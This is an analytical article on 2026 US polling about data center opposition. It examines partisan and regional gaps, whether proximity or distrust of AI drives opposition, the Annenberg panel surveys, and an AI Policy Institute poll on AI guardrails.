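A July survey of 3,424 adults shows how the parties can agree on what to do about data centers while holding different views of AI. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) ran the survey with an energy institute at the University of Chicago and published it in September. Labow (2026) reports in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* that 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 38% to 60%.

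Most of the increase came from Democrats. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned, up from about half the year before, compared with about 4 in 10 Republicans. The gap between the parties roughly doubled in a year, from the 13 points reported for 2025 in EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI than other*.

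The unity in the AP headline is about limits on construction. About 6 in 10 adults, including most Republicans and most Democrats, supported limiting the number of new data centers. Only about 40% of Republicans were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact, so at least a tenth of Republicans must have supported limits without that level of concern. They may have been thinking of electricity prices or water, which worried a majority of adults, or of something the survey didn't ask about.

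The parties also look more alike when polls ask about mild proposals. In a national poll in June, The Center Square asked whether local governments should be cautious about new data centers or encourage them. Majorities of Republicans (58%), independents (64%) and Democrats (65%) favored caution, and results were similar in every region. A Republican can favor caution and still want a data center built, so the 7-point gap between the parties here is compatible with the 27-point gap in Texas.

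### Party matters more than place

In both states with figures for party and place, the party gap was larger. In Texas, it was 27 points, compared with 17 between rural and urban voters. In Wisconsin in February, it was 30 points, compared with 18 between the most and least negative regions. That regional gap is probably exaggerated, because it compares the highest and lowest of five regions with small samples. In Gallup's national poll, the party and regional gaps were about the same size (12 and 13 points), but only the widest of the regional gaps was likely to be real.

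Opposition to data centers also has no consistent urban-rural pattern. Rural voters were more opposed than urban voters in Texas, the largest city was the most negative part of Wisconsin, and Gallup found no meaningful difference between cities, suburbs and rural areas. Democrats were more opposed than Republicans in all three polls. In Texas, though, the share of voters expecting AI to hurt the economy differed nearly as much by place (19 points) as by party (21 points).

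Opinion in states with many data centers does not clearly differ from opinion elsewhere. In June, 66% of Texans who took a side opposed a data center in their community, compared with 71% in the national Economist/YouGov poll a week earlier. Texas would probably be a little below the national figure anyway because it leans Republican. Clark and Halsey found little difference between California, New York, Texas and Florida in December, although Florida has far fewer large data centers than the other three. In Wisconsin, 69% said in March that the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits, as did 69% of adults nationwide in April, The Center Square reported. Virginia's fall in comfort is steeper than any change measured in those states, but it covers three years, and no national poll included the same question in 2023.

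County bans are a poor guide to differences in public opinion. Clark and colleagues found similar support for a state ban in Texas and Michigan, but by late May, 12 Michigan counties had banned data centers and only one Texas county had.

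## The Milltown Partners survey: living near a data center or distrusting AI

Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm that advises leading AI labs, asked whether people oppose data centers because they live near one or because they distrust AI and the companies behind it. The firm concluded that distrust matters more. Its published figures suggest that living near a data center makes little difference, but they don't show how much distrust of AI matters.

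For *Behind the Backlash* (2026), Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters from online panels between May 10 and 20, 2026, with extra respondents in Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina, where companies are building data centers. The stated margin of error is 3 points, the margin for a simple random sample of about 1,070 people. Giving the extra respondents less weight in the national figures would widen the margin, but perhaps not by that much. The report offers clients "the messages most likely to move public opinion", so the firm has a commercial interest in finding that messages matter.

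### Supporting both a data center and a moratorium

In the survey, 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one, but 49% supported a moratorium on new construction and only 16% opposed it. At least 15% of voters therefore supported a moratorium without opposing a data center near home. Those voters could all be among the 28% who took no side on the local question, so the totals don't prove that anyone supported both a moratorium and a data center near home.

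A voter could support both without contradiction. They might want the tax revenue from a data center but also want officials to stop approving new ones until it's settled who pays for the power lines. Axios suggests that a temporary ban could force companies and policymakers to answer questions about costs, water and who benefits. Many voters seem to want data centers on stricter terms. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 42% said data centers bring benefits but should have to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules. Another 29% wanted communities to limit construction, and 14% wanted communities to support it.

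A month before Milltown's survey, Global Strategy Group found a pattern closer to NIMBYism. Voters supported building data centers in the United States by 43% to 34%, but opposed building one in their own community by 44% to 35%. Heatmap, whose May poll overlapped with Milltown's by six days, found twice as much local opposition as Milltown did. Milltown's low local opposition is unusual, so the contrast with responses to its moratorium question may not appear in other surveys.

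### Do opponents live near data centers?

Axios reports that only 8% of opponents said they knew of a data center near their home. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, takes this to mean that opposition has spread well beyond the places with data centers. But the figure doesn't show whether having a data center nearby affects opinion. If few people of any opinion live near one, few opponents will either.

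The comparison requires the share of all voters who knew of a nearby data center. Opponents were 34% of the sample, and 8% of them knew of one, so opponents who knew of one made up 2.7% of all voters. Dividing 2.7% by the share of all voters who knew of one gives the level of opposition among those voters.

| If this share of all voters knew of a data center nearby | Opposition among them would be |
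|---:|---:|
| 4% | 68% |
| 8% | 34% |
| 14% | 19% |
| 23% | 12% |

People who knew of a nearby data center would be twice as opposed as the average voter if the figure were 4%, and just as opposed as the average voter if it were 8%.

Accounts of the survey disagree about the share of respondents who had a data center nearby. Bove writes that 23% of respondents thought there might be one near their home, including 8% who knew for sure. StrategyCorp's *Data Centre Game Plan* (2026), written for Canadian developers, reports that supporters were almost four times as likely as opponents to have one in their community, which would be about 30% of supporters. These figures can't all come from the same question, since 30% of supporters would be 11% of all voters, more than Bove's 8%. StrategyCorp's figures imply that at least 14% of voters had one nearby. Whichever share is right, people who knew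 of a nearby data center were no more opposed than average.

If StrategyCorp is right, people who reported a data center nearby were much less opposed. Experience may have reassured them, or people who like technology may be more likely to notice a data center. Careless answers could also create the gap. If 8% of Milltown's respondents had agreed to everything, about the share of careless respondents in Pew's opt-in samples, they would all count as supporters with a data center nearby. They would make up about a fifth of supporters.

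None of this rules out NIMBYism. Milltown asked about a possible data center near the respondent's home, and people can object to one being built nearby even if they don't already live near one.

### Distance and news

People's answers about living near a data center depend on what they know. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) found that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center, and another 4% live that close only to a planned one. If opponents of data centers are as likely as anyone else to live within five miles of one, more than a third of them do. Some of Milltown's respondents may have taken "near" to mean a few blocks, and others probably didn't know one was nearby.

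Pew found that people living within five miles of an existing or planned data center were about as likely as others to have heard of data centers. They also had similar views of the effects on the environment, home energy costs and local jobs. Those views come from Pew's January survey, before much of the rise in opposition, and don't include whether people support or oppose a local project.

The comparison also confounds distance from a data center with the kind of place people live in. Eighty-seven percent of operating data centers are in urban areas, but 67% of planned ones are in rural areas. If city residents are already more tolerant, as they were in Texas, living near a data center could make them more negative but still no more negative than everyone else. The views of people who have lived near an older urban data center may also not predict how a rural county will react to its first.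 Pew found that 39% of planned data centers are in counties that have none.

Global Strategy Group found that voters in counties with existing or upcoming data centers had roughly the same views as the general population. Rural voters in counties with disputed projects were more negative, with 34% favorable to data centers and 46% unfavorable, compared with 39% and 35% nationally. With 272 interviews in the rural group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Of these rural voters, 54% had heard a lot or some about local projects, compared with 35% of all voters. But a county could count as disputed because of local opposition, so finding more opposition there is partly circular.

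In Pew's survey, opinions differed more by how much people had heard about data centers than by how far they lived from one. A quarter of adults had heard a lot about data centers and half had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative*, 63% of those who had heard a lot called the effect on the environment mostly bad, compared with 48% of those who had heard a little. The figures for nearby quality of life were 51% and 35%, and those for local jobs were 26% and 16%. People who have heard more may be less likely to say they are unsure, which would raise the negative figures even if the balance of opinion stayed the same.

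### Evidence for Milltown's main claim

Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* reports Milltown's central finding, that attitudes toward AI and large technology companies were a stronger indicator of opposition than living near a data center. Milltown distributes the full report through a form on its website. The articles by Redmond Channel Partner, Axios, Bove and StrategyCorp don't give separate levels of opposition for people who trust AI and people who distrust it, or explain how Milltown compared the two indicators.

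The claim is plausible because views of AI's pace and views of data centers had a correlation of about 0.33 in Marquette's Wisconsin poll. But if living near a data center makes almost no difference, many other opinions would also predict opposition better than proximity does. A stronger test would compare how well opposition is predicted by distrust of AI and by the belief that data centers raise electricity bills.

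The claim also combines AI with large technology companies. In ARI's July poll, 80% agreed that such companies have too much power over communities when negotiating data center projects. Someone could agree without objecting to AI. The distrust of developers that Cole describes may likewise concern broken promises to a town. Global Strategy Group asked voters whom they trusted to look out for them when companies build data centers. Net trust was −27 for AI companies and −18 for both technology companies and utilities. Voters trusted AI companies less, but much of the distrust extended to businesses that don't develop AI.

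### The case that data centers stand for AI

Miquel Vila, lead analyst at Data Center Watch, makes a stronger claim than Milltown. "What they oppose is AI," he told Bove about opponents with no data center nearby, adding that they see stopping data centers as a way to stop AI development. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Those counts show that opposition is spreading but don't measure what opponents think of AI. *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026) reports that Data Center Watch shares its recruiting with 10a Labs, which gathers intelligence for AI companies.

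Some opponents probably fit Vila's description, since Public First (2026) found a link between a low opinion of AI and opposition to data centers. In Milltown's survey, some people wanted a moratorium but did not oppose a data center near home, so location can't have been their only motive.

Wanting to stop AI does not explain all local opposition to data centers, since someone with that goal would gain nothing by moving a data center to another state. In Global Strategy Group's poll, 44% of voters opposed a data center in their community but only 34% opposed building them in the United States, so almost a quarter of local opponents, at least, did not oppose them nationally.

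Canada fits Vila's argument better than Public First's international survey suggested. StrategyCorp cites an Ipsos survey in which 67% of Canadians said AI made them nervous, the highest share of any country surveyed. In an Angus Reid poll, 68% said they would oppose a large AI data center within a few blocks of their home, but people might object to almost any large industrial building that close.

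### The case that people object to bills and unfairness

Milltown's respondents named practical concerns most often. According to StrategyCorp, 67% believed that data centers raise household energy bills, 59% that corporations would get the benefits, 57% that data centers use too much water and 55% that they affect house prices. Fewer mentioned noise (36%) or appearance (24%). StrategyCorp attributes these views to opponents, while Bove attributes the ones about bills and corporations to voters. If Bove is right, about half of the people who believed that data centers raise bills did not oppose one near home, since only 34% of all voters did.

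The concern about corporations belongs partly to both explanations. Bove describes it as resentment that the gains from AI will go to companies and not to ordinary people. Someone who feels this way might be satisfied by a tax or a public fund that paid out some of the money, even though such a fund would do nothing to slow AI or make it safer. Bove notes that politicians from Sanders to Trump have supported a fund of this kind.

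Milltown also tested arguments for data centers. The most effective was that they could help families save money through local taxes and commitments to keep utility costs down. It raised support by 11.4 points, more than arguments about AI's benefits or international competition. Sixty percent found a pledge to pay all of a project's energy and infrastructure costs convincing, compared with 41% for a pledge to buy renewable energy. But people who call a pledge convincing haven't necessarily changed their minds. Masley retracted an argument based on another survey for a similar reason. The survey's reported 31-point jump in support was really the share of people who said they had become more supportive.

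Global Strategy Group, working for a clean energy campaign, got a very different result for renewable power. Net support for a local data center rose from −9 to +31 when clean energy would power it instead of fossil fuels. Buying renewable energy to match a data center's electricity use is a weaker promise than running the building on it, which may explain some of the difference. But a 40-point change is hard to explain if most opponents care only about what the computers do. Respondents may also have rated the clean energy version more favorably because it was so obviously better than the fossil fuel version.

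Masley argues that opponents mostly mean what they say about data centers. He is worried about advanced AI but admits that this conclusion would be convenient for him. The companies building the largest data centers are popular, with only 5% of Americans strongly disapproving of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI has stayed about the same since ChatGPT came out, while support for data centers has collapsed. He attributes the collapse mainly to years of news about local harms, some of it wrong. For example, a widely repeated 267% rise in electricity bills was actually a rise in the wholesale price at one point on the New York grid.

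His argument about timing is good evidence against a sudden rise in fear of AI, but steady distrust could still have contributed. If people who had disliked AI for years learned only in 2026 that data centers run it, opposition to them would rise without any change in people's view of AI. His argument about popular companies is weaker, because people can like shopping on Amazon and still think the company bargains too hard with a small town.

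Public comments support Masley. American Sentiment's *America on Data Centers* collected 10,202 comments from local government meetings in 2026. Water was the most common concern, and four in five comments didn't mention AI. But a county board can reject a rezoning or limit water use. It has no power over how companies train AI models, so speakers have a practical reason to talk about water whatever else bothers them.

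Arguments on Reddit were similar. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to classify 798 posts, then grouped the arguments against data centers. Resource use made up 42.8% of these arguments and secretive or disputed siting 34.2%, with no separate group for objections to AI. But their method favored this result, because they told the model to label a post as opposed if it expressed concern about water, electricity, cost or health.

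### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Milltown could test both explanations with the answers it already has, if it asked everyone about AI and bills. It could sort voters into four groups, by whether they distrust AI and whether they expect a data center to raise their bills, and compare opposition across the groups.

| Group of voters | Opposition if distrust of AI is the cause | Opposition if bills are the cause |
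|---|---|---|
| Distrust AI, expect higher bills | high | high |
| Distrust AI, don't expect higher bills | high | low |
| Trust AI, expect higher bills | low | high |
| Trust AI, don't expect higher bills | low | low |

Only the views of the two middle groups can help tell the explanations apart. If both groups were moderately opposed, distrust and bills would each matter. In a related comparison by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. But frequent users were no less negative about data centers. This suggests that people can view AI more favorably without viewing data centers more favorably, although using AI is not the same as trusting it.

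Comparing the four groups would not show what causes opposition to data centers, because people who distrust AI may be quicker to believe that data centers raise bills. An experiment could avoid this problem by telling a random half of respondents that the company must pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data center needs. If bills are the main cause, opposition should be much lower in that half, even among people who distrust AI.

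The experiment would work only if respondents believed the guarantee. Many speakers in American Sentiment's collection doubted that promised benefits would ever arrive, and respondents who doubted the guarantee would stay opposed even if they cared only about their bills. The experiment would therefore need a follow-up question asking whether respondents expected the company to pay.

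## The Annenberg surveys: opposition rose while demand for AI regulation did not change

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans about data centers and AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, mostly surveying the same people. Opposition to new data centers in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61%, while opinions of AI and its regulation hardly changed. If growing opposition to AI had caused the rise, those opinions should have shifted at about the same time.

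### The same people, four months apart

The August topline, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers 1,330 adults in the spring and 1,320 in the summer. The polling company SSRS interviewed 1,241 people both times, or 94% of the summer sample. *Institutions of Democracy National Panel* (Su, Boote and Olzinski, 2024) describes how SSRS recruited the panel from a random sample of home addresses. The panel includes only U.S. citizens. People who agree to answer repeated surveys about democracy may follow politics more closely than most, so SSRS adjusts the results for civic engagement and past vote as well as for age, education and race.

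The data center question offered a neutral option and did not mention AI, although it appeared among questions about AI. For the regulation question, respondents chose between saying the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount.

| Share of adults | Feb.–March | June–July | Change between surveys | Change among people interviewed twice (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
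| Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% | 61% | +11.8 | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |
| Support them | 21% | 14% | −6.9 | −7.1 (−10.1 to −4.0) |
| Say government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5 | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Expect AI's impact on the country to be negative | 42% | 39% | −2.4 | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |

The increase in opposition came from the share strongly opposed, which rose from 31% to 44%, while the share somewhat opposed fell from 18% to 16%.

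The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes demand for regulation as unchanged, which is correct only in the sense that the change was not statistically significant. Among people interviewed twice, the confidence interval for the change barely includes zero and extends to 7 points, so demand may well have grown a little. Opposition grew by about 9 points more than demand did, and the margin of error on that difference is at most about 7 points.

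Most polls on data centers draw a new sample each time, so part of any change may come from reaching different people. Interviewing the same people, as the Annenberg surveys did, removes much of that uncertainty and narrows the interval for the rise in opposition from about 10 points wide to 7. It also shows that at least 12% of the panel moved into opposition, and the share is higher if anyone moved the other way.

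Some people's views of data centers probably changed more than others' between spring and summer. The correlation between a person's spring and summer answers about data centers was 0.55, compared with 0.64 for their answers about AI's impact on the country. If everyone had become more negative by the same amount, the correlation would have been near 1. Part of the variation is noise, because people choose between "somewhat" and "strongly" a little differently on different days.

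One drawback of repeated interviews is that a person asked about data centers in March may notice the next news story about them and form a firmer opinion than they otherwise would have. This can't be the main reason for the rise, because POLITICO's polls, which did not use this kind of panel, found a 13-point increase between January and July.

### What a stable view of AI rules out

The public did not turn against AI in general during those months, so that did not cause the rise in opposition to data centers. The share of people expecting AI to harm the country grew by 2.3 points even at the top of the interval. Even if all of these additional people had also begun to oppose data centers, they would account for less than a fifth of the 12.5-point rise.

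This counts against the explanation from Seb Wride of Public First, who said in ITIF's release that the fast growth in opposition since the start of the year reflects "growing concern about AI in general". Some polls do show growing concern, but over a longer period. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had worsened after improving for two years, most sharply among young adults. The increase Quinnipiac measured had happened before Annenberg finished its spring survey, so it can't by itself explain the later rise in opposition.

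Pew Research Center's surveys show a similar contrast. In June, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center, 2026). That share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Views of data centers changed much faster, as Kennedy reports.

| Share of adults who call data centers mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Change |
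|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | +15 |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | +12 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | +19 |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | +9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | +9 |

Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the Annenberg surveys, suggested in WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) that opposition rose because of greater press coverage and data centers' effect on electricity bills.

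Pew Research Center's January survey allows a rough test of the effect of news. In that survey, 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers gave a negative answer about home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. If by August everyone had heard at least a little, a third had heard a lot, and people at each level answered as they had in January, the national figure would be 50%, which is what Pew found. News alone explains the August figure for quality of life less well, because nearly nine in ten adults would need to have heard a lot about data centers, and many were still unfamiliar with them.

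The Annenberg surveys can't test the explanation about bills because the center did not repeat its question about household utility costs in the summer. In the spring, 38% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on those costs and 26% were not sure. Respondents might have kept the same overall view of AI while becoming much more worried about its effect on their electricity bills. This is plausible because Heatmap found that the share of voters blaming data centers for higher prices roughly doubled in nine months.

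Levendusky also told WHYY that the opposition is not NIMBYism, because people who live near proposed sites are as opposed as people who live far from them. As with Milltown's survey, equal opposition doesn't rule out NIMBYism, because Annenberg asked everyone about new data centers in their own area.

The stable totals also don't show that opinions of AI were irrelevant to who turned against data centers. In the spring, 65% of respondents wanted more AI regulation. Opposition to data centers could have risen by 18 points among them and not at all among everyone else, or by 12 points in both groups, and the published totals would be the same. Annenberg could distinguish these cases by comparing how much opposition rose among people who gave different answers on regulation in the spring, but it has not published that comparison.

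### Parties and age groups

| Annenberg surveys | Oppose a local data center, spring | Summer | Too little AI regulation, spring | Summer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Democrats | 57% | 69% | 77% | 80% |
| Independents | 51% | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Aged 18–29 | 58% | 70% | 70% | 74% |
| Aged 30–49 | 52% | 60% | 57% | 64% |
| Aged 50–64 | 45% | 58% | 65% | 67% |
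| Aged 65 and over | 41% | 57% | 73% | 70% |

In the summer, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed local data centers and wanted more AI regulation. Democrats were the most likely to hold each view, but the parties were further apart on regulation (22 points) than on data centers (15 points). The wording may partly explain this, because the regulation question asked people to judge what the government had done, and Democrats had a reason to criticize the government while Donald Trump was president. In the spring survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump at regulating AI. Even so, the gap was narrower than on any other issue the center asked about, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

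In Annenberg's surveys, opposition rose slightly more among Republicans than among Democrats, but in POLITICO's polls it rose almost three times as much among Harris voters as among Trump voters between January and July. This may be because Democrats turned against data centers earlier. Marquette's Wisconsin polls would fit that explanation, because nearly all of the rise among Democrats there came before the end of February, and opposition then grew more among Republicans until July. The small change among independents in Annenberg's surveys means little, because each survey included only about 160 of them and the margin of error on the change is about 14 points.

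The share of independents who wanted more regulation was 61% in both the spring and summer surveys. In May, the center reported the spring figure as 72%, but by August it had classified respondents' party identification somewhat differently, and that change alone lowered the figure to 61%. Comparing the 72% reported in May with the summer's 61% would wrongly suggest that independents' support had fallen.

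Age shows more clearly how the two opinions can diverge. In the spring, people aged 65 and over were the most likely to want more AI regulation and the least likely to oppose a local data center. Their opposition then rose by 16 points, the most of any age group, while their demand for regulation fell by 3. Among adults under 30, opposition to data centers rose by 12 points while the share expecting AI to harm the country fell from 53% to 47%. That fall could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that young people turned against data centers because they had become more pessimistic about AI.

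### People who use AI

The center sorted respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month. In the summer, 21% had not used it, 45% had used it between once and "a few times", and 34% had used it many times or almost every day.

| Summer survey | Expect AI to harm the country | Oppose a local data center | Too little AI regulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-users | 54% | 64% | 71% |
| Light users | 40% | 60% | 70% |
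| Frequent users | 29% | 60% | 63% |

Frequent users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect harm, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the gap remained after accounting for party, age, sex, education, income, race and religion. How much people had heard about AI made no difference once the analysis included how much they used it. Other polls show the same link. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults.

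Frequent AI users were about as opposed to a local data center as everyone else, even though using AI might make people more comfortable with it, or people who dislike it may avoid using it.

The center also found that AI use in the spring did not predict opposition in the summer. If some people had stopped using AI in protest at a local data center, a summer measure of use would count them as non-users, and non-users would look more opposed even if using AI had no effect on anyone's opinion. Measuring use months earlier mostly avoids this problem.

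It is tempting to conclude that opinions of AI have nothing to do with opposition to data centers, but the gap one should expect is small to begin with. In Marquette's Wisconsin poll, people who thought AI was moving too quickly were 34 points more likely than others to say that the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. Suppose that people who expect AI to harm the country are also 34 points more likely than others to oppose a local data center. Because non-users and frequent users differ by only 25 points in how many expect harm, their opposition would differ by

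0.25 × 34 ≈ 8.5 points

The actual difference was 4 points, with a margin of error of about 9 or 10, so the Annenberg figures are compatible with either a link as strong as Wisconsin's or no link at all. The comparison counts most against a simple version of the AI explanation, in which people who become comfortable with AI would stop minding data centers, because 60 percent of the people who used AI most were still opposed.

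In Annenberg's summer survey, 17% of frequent chatbot users and 11% of non-users supported a local data center, a gap that could be due to chance. Clark and Halsey's survey for Caltech had found a clearer difference, with regular chatbot users more supportive than other people. That may be because the Caltech survey described the data center as a place for training AI.

AI use also seems to have little connection with wanting regulation. The 8-point gap between non-users and frequent users is within the margin of error, and most people in both groups thought the government had done too little.

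### How many people hold both views

Annenberg has not published a crosstab of opposition to data centers by views on AI regulation. Its toplines break down both questions by party, and the August topline also breaks them down by AI use and age. The methods report covers recruitment and weighting. The center must have the figures, since it asked every respondent both questions.

The totals still limit how large or small the overlap between the two groups can be. The table uses the unrounded summer figures, 60.6% opposed to data centers and 67.9% wanting more AI regulation. It also shows the overlap if the two views were as closely linked as opinions of data centers and of AI's pace were in Wisconsin (a phi of 0.33).

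| If the link between the two views is | Hold both views | Want more regulation, among opponents | Among everyone else |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As negative as possible | 29% | 47% | 100% |
| Absent | 41% | 68% | 68% |
| As strong as in Wisconsin | 49% | 80% | 49% |
| As positive as possible | 61% | 100% | 19% |

Between 29% and 61% of adults both oppose a local data center and think the government has done too little to regulate AI. At least 49% of Democrats and at least 12% of Republicans hold both views, but the party figures do not narrow the national range. Party differences alone would produce a correlation (phi) of only about 0.03 between the two views, so any substantial association would have to come from differences between people in the same party.

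The share of people who both oppose data centers and want AI regulated has probably grown since the spring, whether or not the two views are linked. If they were unrelated at both dates, that share would have risen from 32% to 41% just because more people opposed data centers. Politicians and campaigners may therefore meet many more people who hold both views, even if opponents of data centers are no more likely than anyone else to want AI regulated.

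The closest published crosstab, in the May topline (also titled Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), breaks down views on regulation by the impact people expect AI to have on the country. Among those who expected a very negative impact, 83% thought the government had done too little, compared with 57% of those who expected equal harm and benefit and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. Among everyone who expected a negative impact, the figure was 81%, compared with about 54% of all other respondents (a phi of about 0.28). Pessimism about AI clearly goes with wanting regulation, but the crosstab doesn't show whether opposition to data centers does too, because two opinions can each be linked to pessimism about AI without being linked to each other.

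Even a complete crosstab would not show which rules respondents want. Someone who chooses "too little" may want anything from a labeling rule to strict licensing, and may still reject a pause in AI development, which CNBC asked about in October.

A later survey by the University of Southern California's (USC) Center for Climate Journalism and Communication, which belongs to a different Annenberg institution, asked about regulation of both AI and data centers. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that in October, 76% of 2,980 adults said the government was doing too little to regulate AI and 78% said the same about data centers. At least 54% must therefore have said both. The two figures were also nearly identical within each party, at 86% and 88% among Democrats and 68% and 69% among Republicans. Many respondents may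 have been expressing one general opinion, that the government is too easy on technology companies. The survey also found that 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centers, and 59% had no trust in the national government on the issue.

The 54% is a firmer result than any the Pennsylvania surveys can support, but it concerns a different pair of views. Someone who wants stricter government regulation of data centers may be glad to have one in town once those rules are in place.

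## The AI Policy Institute poll: whether safety rules make a data center acceptable

Some people who oppose a local data center might accept one if the government regulated the AI running in it. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI and polls the public about it, tested this in June 2026 by asking voters whether they would accept a data center with and without AI rules. Far more voters accepted one with rules. The institute concluded that opposition depends less on data centers themselves than on whether they come with rules. But about two-thirds of the people who refused a data center without AI rules seem to have refused one with them too. Conditions unrelated to AI also raise acceptance a great deal.

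### Three choices about one data center

The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in web panels on June 10 and 11, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the questions, which used three options:

- No new data centers in the respondent's community.
- Data centers in the community with "no AI-specific regulation". Users of AI models would be responsible for any illegal activity, and the companies that make the models would face no additional rules.
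- Data centers in the community with "AI guardrails". These might cover safety, security, transparency and extreme risks, as well as help for workers, such as retraining.

Each question paired two of the options and asked which approach the respondent would prefer.

| Choice offered (first option – second option) | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Data center without AI rules – no data center | 21–57 | 19–63 | 30–49 | 14–59 |
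| Data center without AI rules – data center with guardrails | 6–73 | 8–72 | 6–76 | 5–71 |
| Data center with guardrails – no data center | 47–38 | 44–44 | 54–29 | 42–41 |

The institute's press release gives a few of these figures as a point higher or lower, including 74% to 6% for the second choice.

The crosstabs from AI Policy Institute (2026) list all 1,007 voters under each of the three questions, so everyone saw every offer and this was not a split-sample experiment. If they answered in the numbered order, they first considered a data center without AI rules and then saw guardrails presented as an improvement. Some may have changed their answer because they took the contrast as a cue to do so.

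Because the poll asked the same people both questions, the totals show how many must have changed their answers. Refusals fell from 57% to 38%, so at least 19% of voters would keep out a data center without AI rules but not one with guardrails. Acceptance rose more, from 21% to 47%, because fewer people were unsure. Nearly everyone who refused the data center with guardrails probably also refused the one without. If so, guardrails changed the answers of about a third of those who refused at first, while the other two-thirds still didn't want a data center.

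The voters who changed their minds may not have been thinking about safety. Retraining for workers is an economic benefit, and someone worried about losing a job to AI might accept the data center for that alone. The guardrails also wouldn't reduce the building's noise, water use or effect on electricity bills, which may be why so many people still refused.

### What the party figures measure

AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a local data center built with guardrails. These figures can't come from the question in which 47% of all voters accepted one. Democrats were 35% of the sample and Republicans 34%, so if those shares of each party had accepted it, they alone would have made up

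0.35 × 72% + 0.34 × 77% ≈ 51%

of all voters, even if every independent had refused.

The party figures come from the question that asked respondents to choose between a data center with guardrails and one without. Those who wanted neither could avoid choosing only by answering "not sure", and most of them probably picked the version they disliked less. When Democrats could refuse the data center with guardrails, they split evenly, with 44% accepting it and 44% refusing it. At least 16% of Democrats chose that data center over the one without guardrails and then refused it.

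The release also says that the data center gets "majority support" once it comes with guardrails, but only Republicans gave it a majority. Among all voters, 47% supported it and 38% refused.

The question without an option to refuse in effect measures support for AI regulation. Earlier in the survey, voters chose guardrails over no regulation for AI systems by 78% to 8%, in a question that did not mention data centers. The result for data centers, 73% to 6%, is nearly the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that summer that two-thirds of adults say the government does too little to regulate AI, so almost any proposal that includes AI rules will beat the same proposal without them.

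### A combination the poll left out

The institute's three options were a data center with national AI guardrails, a data center without them, and no data center. The institute didn't specify whether the country would have AI guardrails under the third option.

Someone who wanted AI regulated but didn't want a data center nearby therefore had no option that clearly offered both. In the last of the three questions, that person could accept the data center to get the rules, or refuse it and perhaps give up the rules. Nobody has to make this trade, since a law on AI safety would apply to a company's models wherever its computers were. Some of the 47% may have accepted a data center they didn't want because it seemed to be the only way to support regulation.

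The survey's totals allow only a rough estimate of how many voters both refused a data center without AI rules and preferred guardrails to no regulation, the group most relevant to this subject. Since 57% gave the first answer and 78% gave the second, between 35% and 57% gave both. The share would be 44% if the two answers were unrelated. The crosstabs divide the answers by sex, party, race, education, age and 2024 vote, but not by answers to other questions.

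Another pair of questions suggests that objections to data centers go beyond objections to AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 21% of voters chose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's over guardrails, while 38% chose no data center over one with guardrails. At least 17% of voters therefore rejected the data center without choosing the ban.

### Whether guardrails reassured the most worried voters

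If guardrails work by easing people's fear of AI, they should change more answers in groups that are more worried about it. The survey also included a question on whether voters were more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about its risks, which allows a rough check.

| Likely voters | More concerned than excited about AI | Refuse a data center without AI rules | Refuse one with guardrails | Drop |
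|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aged 18–34 | 41% | 49% | 27% | 22 |
| Aged 35–49 | 50% | 56% | 40% | 16 |
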